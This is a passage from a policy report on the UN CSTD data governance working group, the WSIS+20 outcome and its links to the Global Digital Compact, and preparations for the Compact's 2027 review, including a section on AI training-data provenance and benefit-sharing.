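No member seems to have answered Gurumurthy directly in public, but the group made some attempt to connect the four tracks. Its September 2025 agenda included a "Rolling Document" with key elements from all of them (CSTD, 2025). The March 2026 agenda included a discussion of the links between them, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

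The case for connecting the tracks is strong, but it doesn't establish the rest of Gurumurthy's argument. Gurumurthy also asks the group to adopt a "global political economy lens" and describes the digital economy as neocolonial. A Canadian delegate could accept that the tracks overlap and reject both the lens and the description. Separate tracks have the advantage of following the Compact's list, which every government has accepted.

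After the first few meetings, governments asked to hear more from existing projects. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026) took this request as a sign of a different weakness, that the debate on principles lacked enough practical evidence. In February 2026, the office held a workshop for members with people who run shared data collections.

### Where AI comes in

The adopted terms do not mention AI, but members have raised it since the first meeting. Wong described data as an input to AI. Reyna Jenkyns of the World Data System, a scientific data network, said that when developers use Indigenous data to train AI, provenance (the record of where data came from) is critical. The zero draft of the group's progress report states that "AI systems depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and concludes that data governance and AI governance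 need to be coordinated.

The sentence comes from an undated brief by Melamed's organization, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which wanted the group to say much more. The brief treats data governance as distinct from AI governance but necessary to it, and fits its proposals under the four subjects of the group's existing mandate. This approach is sensible because the group has no mandate on AI.

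The brief calls for common expectations on documenting the origin and license of training data and any changes made to it. With such records, an auditor could tell whether a biased result came from the data or the model's design, and a community could find out whether a developer had used its data. The records would also help developers detect AI-generated material, which can degrade later models trained on it.

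The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data also wants different rules for training data and for the data people enter when using a finished system. A company can delete a user's prompt fairly easily, but it may be unable to remove personal information from a trained model. If countries' rules differ, companies may also train their models where protection is weakest.

On benefit-sharing, the brief covers the workers who label data, often in poorer countries and on short contracts, as well as the authors and communities whose material goes into training. It proposes minimum labor standards, clearer licenses and collective payment schemes. It also suggests data trusts, institutions that would negotiate on behalf of many people.

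ODET identified a serious obstacle to the payment schemes. Once developers have combined many datasets in an AI system, it is hard to work out how much each one contributed, and so what its owners should receive. One way around this is to charge for access upfront. The office cites a South African speech dataset that African researchers can use for free, while others pay a fee that funds the collection of more local data. This approach depends on someone controlling access to the data, so it offers little to people whose data is already public or part of a trained model.

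### Drafting the report

In November 2025 Kah told the Commission that the group would prepare its report for the April 2026 session. By then members had asked the secretariat whether the report had to reach the Assembly before its eighty-first session opened. If not, the group could wait for the Commission's 2027 meeting. The bureau had originally planned for the earlier date, and its draft terms required the group to submit its report before 10 September 2026.

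The group missed that date. In March 2026 its agenda still covered the outline of the report. Members were due to discuss the zero draft on 18 and 19 June, two months after the Commission's session, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. Two more meetings were scheduled for 8–9 September (UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*) and 4–5 November (UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*). The notice for each meeting still gives its purpose as preparing the progress report.

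The group's recommendations, if it has agreed on any, are not yet known. It is also unclear how much of the AI brief the drafters accepted. The report will probably be short. Ávila expected it to be "extremely synthetic", perhaps under thirty pages, and thought this would make it harder to write. Ashton-Hart suggested that the group need not resolve every subject and could give the Assembly an initial report with directions for the next stage.

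## Reporting and review alongside WSIS

The Commission has responded to the Compact's request to consider how to "contribute further" mainly by including the Compact in its annual review of WSIS. In 2025 it proposed a joint roadmap for the two processes, which UN agencies now submit to it. The first draft of the WSIS+20 outcome also gave the Commission the task of reviewing progress on the Compact itself, but governments removed this before they adopted the text in December 2025.

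### The reporting chain

Information about WSIS passes through five stages, shown here with the dates for 2026:

1. The UN agencies that look after the action lines report on their work.
2. The Secretary-General compiles a progress report.
3. The Commission debates the report and drafts a resolution. It held the debate on 21 April and adopted the draft on 24 April.
4. ECOSOC votes on the draft or adopts it by consensus. On 21 July ECOSOC (2026) adopted it as *Assessment of the progress made* (resolution 2026/13).
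5. The General Assembly receives the result. The Secretary-General's report is also an Assembly document, so governments outside the Commission and ECOSOC can read the same evidence.

The Compact's implementation map was meant to be included at the second stage, in the Secretary-General's report. The Commission held its main debate, the twenty-year review of WSIS, from 7 to 11 April 2025. The detailed version of the map, the annex to the UN's *GDC Implementation Map* (2025), is dated 30 July. It was ready for the Assembly's WSIS+20 talks that autumn, but the Commission had already finished its contribution to them.

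The annex is a long table in which UN officials listed, for each commitment in the Compact, the initiatives that support it, milestones for the work that the UN leads or assists, and the related Sustainable Development Goals and action lines. They took most of this from an earlier table, known as the matrix, by the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). UNGIS is a group of UN agencies that coordinates work on WSIS, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is its secretariat. The officials added plans from another inter-agency body, the Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ITU and ODET chair jointly.

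Some entries in the matrix are useful. In a February 2025 draft, ITU's *WSIS Process and 2030 Agenda* (2025), the agencies matched the promise to connect every school and hospital with the action lines on e-health and e-learning, and with Giga, an existing project to connect schools. Other entries are only loosely related to the commitments. Under the needs of people in underserved areas, the agencies listed kiosks where retired UN staff can prove to the pension fund that they are still alive. In ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents*, they linked a commitment on online violence to e-agriculture and matched several other commitments with every action line. The matrix shows which agencies are doing something related to a commitment, but not whether they are doing enough or whether governments are keeping their promises.

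### The twenty-year review

In 2023, ECOSOC asked the Commission to consult governments and others in preparation for WSIS+20. At a July 2025 meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025), Ángel González Sanz, the Commission's secretary, said that two years of consultations had produced four priorities for aligning WSIS with the Compact: closing digital divides, making digital technology safe and trustworthy, supporting the Sustainable Development Goals, and giving developing countries more say in international decisions. Participants also wanted to strengthen existing forums instead of creating parallel ones.

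The Commission put these views into a draft resolution, which ECOSOC adopted on 29 July 2025, according to *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025), a report by the civil society project CADE. Six of the resolution's paragraphs dealt with the Compact. In the most concrete one, ECOSOC recommended that the Assembly ask UNGIS for a joint implementation roadmap and have it presented to the Commission in 2026. ECOSOC also planned to send the Assembly a summary of the Commission's discussions and the secretariat's report on the consultations.

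Digital Watch reports that several delegates at the April session called for a stronger Commission where governments would make important decisions on digital policy, including AI and data governance, and review progress on the Compact.

### The argument over joining the two processes

The speakers at the July meeting all wanted to avoid parallel systems for WSIS and the Compact. Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, who led the WSIS+20 talks with Suela Janina of Albania, noted that the UN was under pressure to cut duplication. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, argued that governments had already built the Compact on WSIS principles and forums, but he did not want them to use the talks to weaken what they had agreed in 2024. The meeting therefore left open how closely to join WSIS and the Compact.

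Lokaale and Janina's *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), which ITU circulated in September, went further than the Commission had. It called for a joint roadmap to "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS system. The Secretary-General would report to the Commission every year on both agreements, and ECOSOC would oversee both. The Commission would assess progress on the Compact's commitments and advise ECOSOC on them. This would have given the Compact a yearly review, although in 2024 governments had rejected even a review every two years.

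Switzerland supported the joint roadmap but complained that the clauses on follow-up overlapped. Under one clause, the agencies in charge of each action line had to write roadmaps, while under another, UNGIS had to write a joint one. The Commission was to consider the joint roadmap in 2026, and the Assembly was to review its outcomes as well. Switzerland asked the co-facilitators to reconcile these provisions.

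In its marked-up *Zero Draft* (2025), the European Union proposed that UNGIS be the UN's primary body for coordinating digital work among agencies, and that the Commission review the joint roadmap as well as receive it. It also wanted the agencies to consult widely on the action-line roadmaps, report on them together through UNGIS, and focus on results. The action-line roadmaps were the EU's own idea, which Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission had presented in July as a practical way to work the Compact's principles into WSIS.

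The G77 was more suspicious of UNGIS. In its marked-up *Zero Draft* (2025), it reserved its position on the joint roadmap and asked for clarification of the group's mandate. It insisted that follow-up remain "intergovernmental", whereas UNGIS consists of agencies. It proposed that governments "take decisions" on digital cooperation, which could include new action lines, in existing UN bodies, particularly the Commission. It also wanted the next full WSIS review in 2030 instead of 2035, so that governments could respond sooner to changes in technology.

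Both groups therefore wanted a stronger Commission, but the EU wanted it to supervise how agencies coordinated their work, while the G77 wanted governments to decide policy there. Neither group deleted the clause that would have had the Commission review progress on the Compact, and it is unclear who persuaded the co-facilitators to remove it.

The co-facilitators had already begun to loosen the connection between the two processes in their next draft, which, according to CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*, emphasized "alignment" more than "integration".

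### The December 2025 outcome

The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December 2025 as resolution 80/173, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. Governments kept both kinds of roadmap but gave the Commission a smaller role than the zero draft had. Seven months later, ECOSOC restored a small part of that role.

| Subject | Zero draft, September 2025 | Assembly, December 2025 | ECOSOC, July 2026 |
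|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's report | Yearly, on WSIS and the Compact | Every two years, on WSIS | Every two years, on WSIS |
| Commission's role | Review WSIS and the Compact | Review WSIS and give input to the Compact's 2027 review | Review WSIS, with a role in the Compact's "follow-up and review process" |
| Joint roadmap | Integrate the Compact into the WSIS system | Strengthen coherence between the two | Yearly updates with timelines and targets |
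| Action-line roadmaps | Due in 2027 | Due in 2027, with links to the Compact | Due in 2027, with measurable targets |
| Next full WSIS review | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |

Governments partly dealt with Switzerland's complaint. They told the action-line agencies to coordinate their roadmaps with UNGIS, and replaced the Assembly's review of the joint roadmap with a call to "take into account" its outcomes. They also encouraged the Compact's high-level meeting in 2027 to consider whether the two processes had become more coherent.

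Governments found it harder to agree on financing. *WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights organization Global Partners Digital, describes the G77 as seeking new financial mechanisms for infrastructure and training in developing countries. The United States opposed any new mechanism, and the EU preferred to coordinate existing ones better. Governments compromised by inviting ITU to set up an internal task force of UN agencies. Its mandate, quoted in ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, is to assess gaps, recommend ways to strengthen financing, and report to the Commission in 2027, all "within existing resources".

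The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, criticized the plan for lacking a serious framework and leaving out expertise from outside the UN. Global Partners Digital said that without a credible route to funding, people may doubt that governments can keep their promises. The task force could still produce useful recommendations, and governments also invited it to monitor financial commitments. But it has no money to distribute, and any new fund would face the same American objection.

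Global Partners Digital found a similar gap in human rights. Governments confirmed that the UN human rights office should help with every action line, but gave it no extra resources. The group also wanted a clearer signal about technologies that are incompatible with human rights law.

### The first joint roadmap

UNGIS published its *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) on 15 April 2026, five days before the Commission's session. Zhang (2026), the session's chair, told ECOSOC in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* that participants from 95 countries attended. The Commission's consultation on the roadmap therefore reached well beyond its 43 members.

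Most speakers welcomed the draft road map but asked for a more practical one, according to the automatic transcripts in the CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026). Switzerland called for a "2.0 version" with timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes. The EU wanted "to move from mapping to implementation". The United Kingdom asked for an analysis of obstacles and plans for overcoming them, and supported an informal group through which people outside government could advise UNGIS.

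Portugal objected to the content, saying the agencies had gone beyond the December agreement in places and given parts of the WSIS system too central a role. ODET wanted the roadmap to cover more bodies outside that system, including the second AI Dialogue in New York in 2027. APC found too little on human rights bodies and on national and regional internet governance forums. These requests conflict, because a roadmap that includes every relevant UN process could easily become another matrix.

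The Commission adopted much of the Swiss position. In the resulting resolution, ECOSOC called for yearly updates with "detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets", which is almost the same wording Switzerland had used in the consultation. The Swiss and Brazilian vice-chairs had led the informal talks on the draft. ECOSOC also asked the action-line agencies to brief the Commission before each annual session, which should give members more recent information in years without a report from the Secretary-General.

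ECOSOC went a little further than the Assembly by reaffirming the Commission's role in the Compact's "follow-up and review process", citing its own 2006 resolution on WSIS. That resolution cannot have covered an agreement from 2024, so the source of this role is unclear. ECOSOC may have meant only the Commission's input to the 2027 meeting. Governments that want the Commission to review the Compact regularly could still cite the passage, although the Assembly had declined to give the Commission that task.

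ECOSOC "requests" the data governance working group to report to the Assembly on time, whereas the Compact only encourages it to do so.

### Preparing the 2027 high-level review

As of early December 2026, the President of the General Assembly does not appear to have appointed the two co-facilitators for the Compact's high-level meeting, but can still do so before the current session ends. A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027, well before the meeting.

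In December 2025 the General Assembly placed the meeting in 2027, which means between September and the end of the year. The Commission's session in April is therefore its last chance to prepare a contribution. By then it should have several documents to draw on:

- the action-line roadmaps, with their links to the Compact;
- an updated joint roadmap;
- the task force's recommendations on financing;
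- a review of the indicators that UN agencies use to measure digital development;
- the working group's progress report on data governance.

The move to a two-year cycle means that no Secretary-General's report on WSIS is due in 2027, since the last came in 2026 and the next is due in 2028. The provisional agenda that the Commission on Science and Technology for Development adopted for April 2027 lists a Secretary-General's report on data governance but none on WSIS. ECOSOC also decided that the Commission would next revisit its WSIS resolution in 2028, "unless otherwise agreed". In 2027, when its views on the Compact matter most, the Commission may therefore have no WSIS resolution in which to send them to New York.

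The Commission could still agree to draft a WSIS resolution, or it could use its yearly resolution on science and technology. It could also, as in 2025, have ECOSOC send the General Assembly a summary of its discussions with the supporting documents. Governments have not said which option they prefer.

The scope of the review is also unsettled. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) warned in September that a procedural decision could fix the scope before the new Secretary-General arrives. Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the UN University's policy research centre, fears a narrow review that covers only the Compact's paragraphs. Governments would then miss the chance to examine the many other arrangements that now shape digital policy, such as the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica, a US-led effort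 on AI supply chains.

The members of these arrangements choose who can join. Schoemaker argues that countries with little to trade must join on terms set by others, or stay out and adapt to standards they had no part in writing. Every country has a seat at the UN, so a wide review there would let poorer countries judge all these arrangements against one set of expectations. Proposals based on this argument include peer review among governments and a UN assessment of data quality and provenance, which the Commission's working group covers only in part.

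There is a reasonable case for a narrower review. The Assembly said the meeting's purpose was to review progress on the Compact, and governments that belong to other arrangements may refuse to let the UN assess those arrangements. Portugal has already objected to UN agencies expanding the roles of WSIS bodies, and reviewing organizations outside the UN would go much further beyond the mandate. A narrow review could also be more demanding if governments used it to check specific promises, many of which are due in 2030.

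A wider agenda would also mean more meetings and technical papers, which small delegations already struggle to follow. Schoemaker acknowledges this and wants the UN to fund their participation while opening up the process. That would need money that governments did not provide in December 2025, when they asked their financing task force to work within existing resources.
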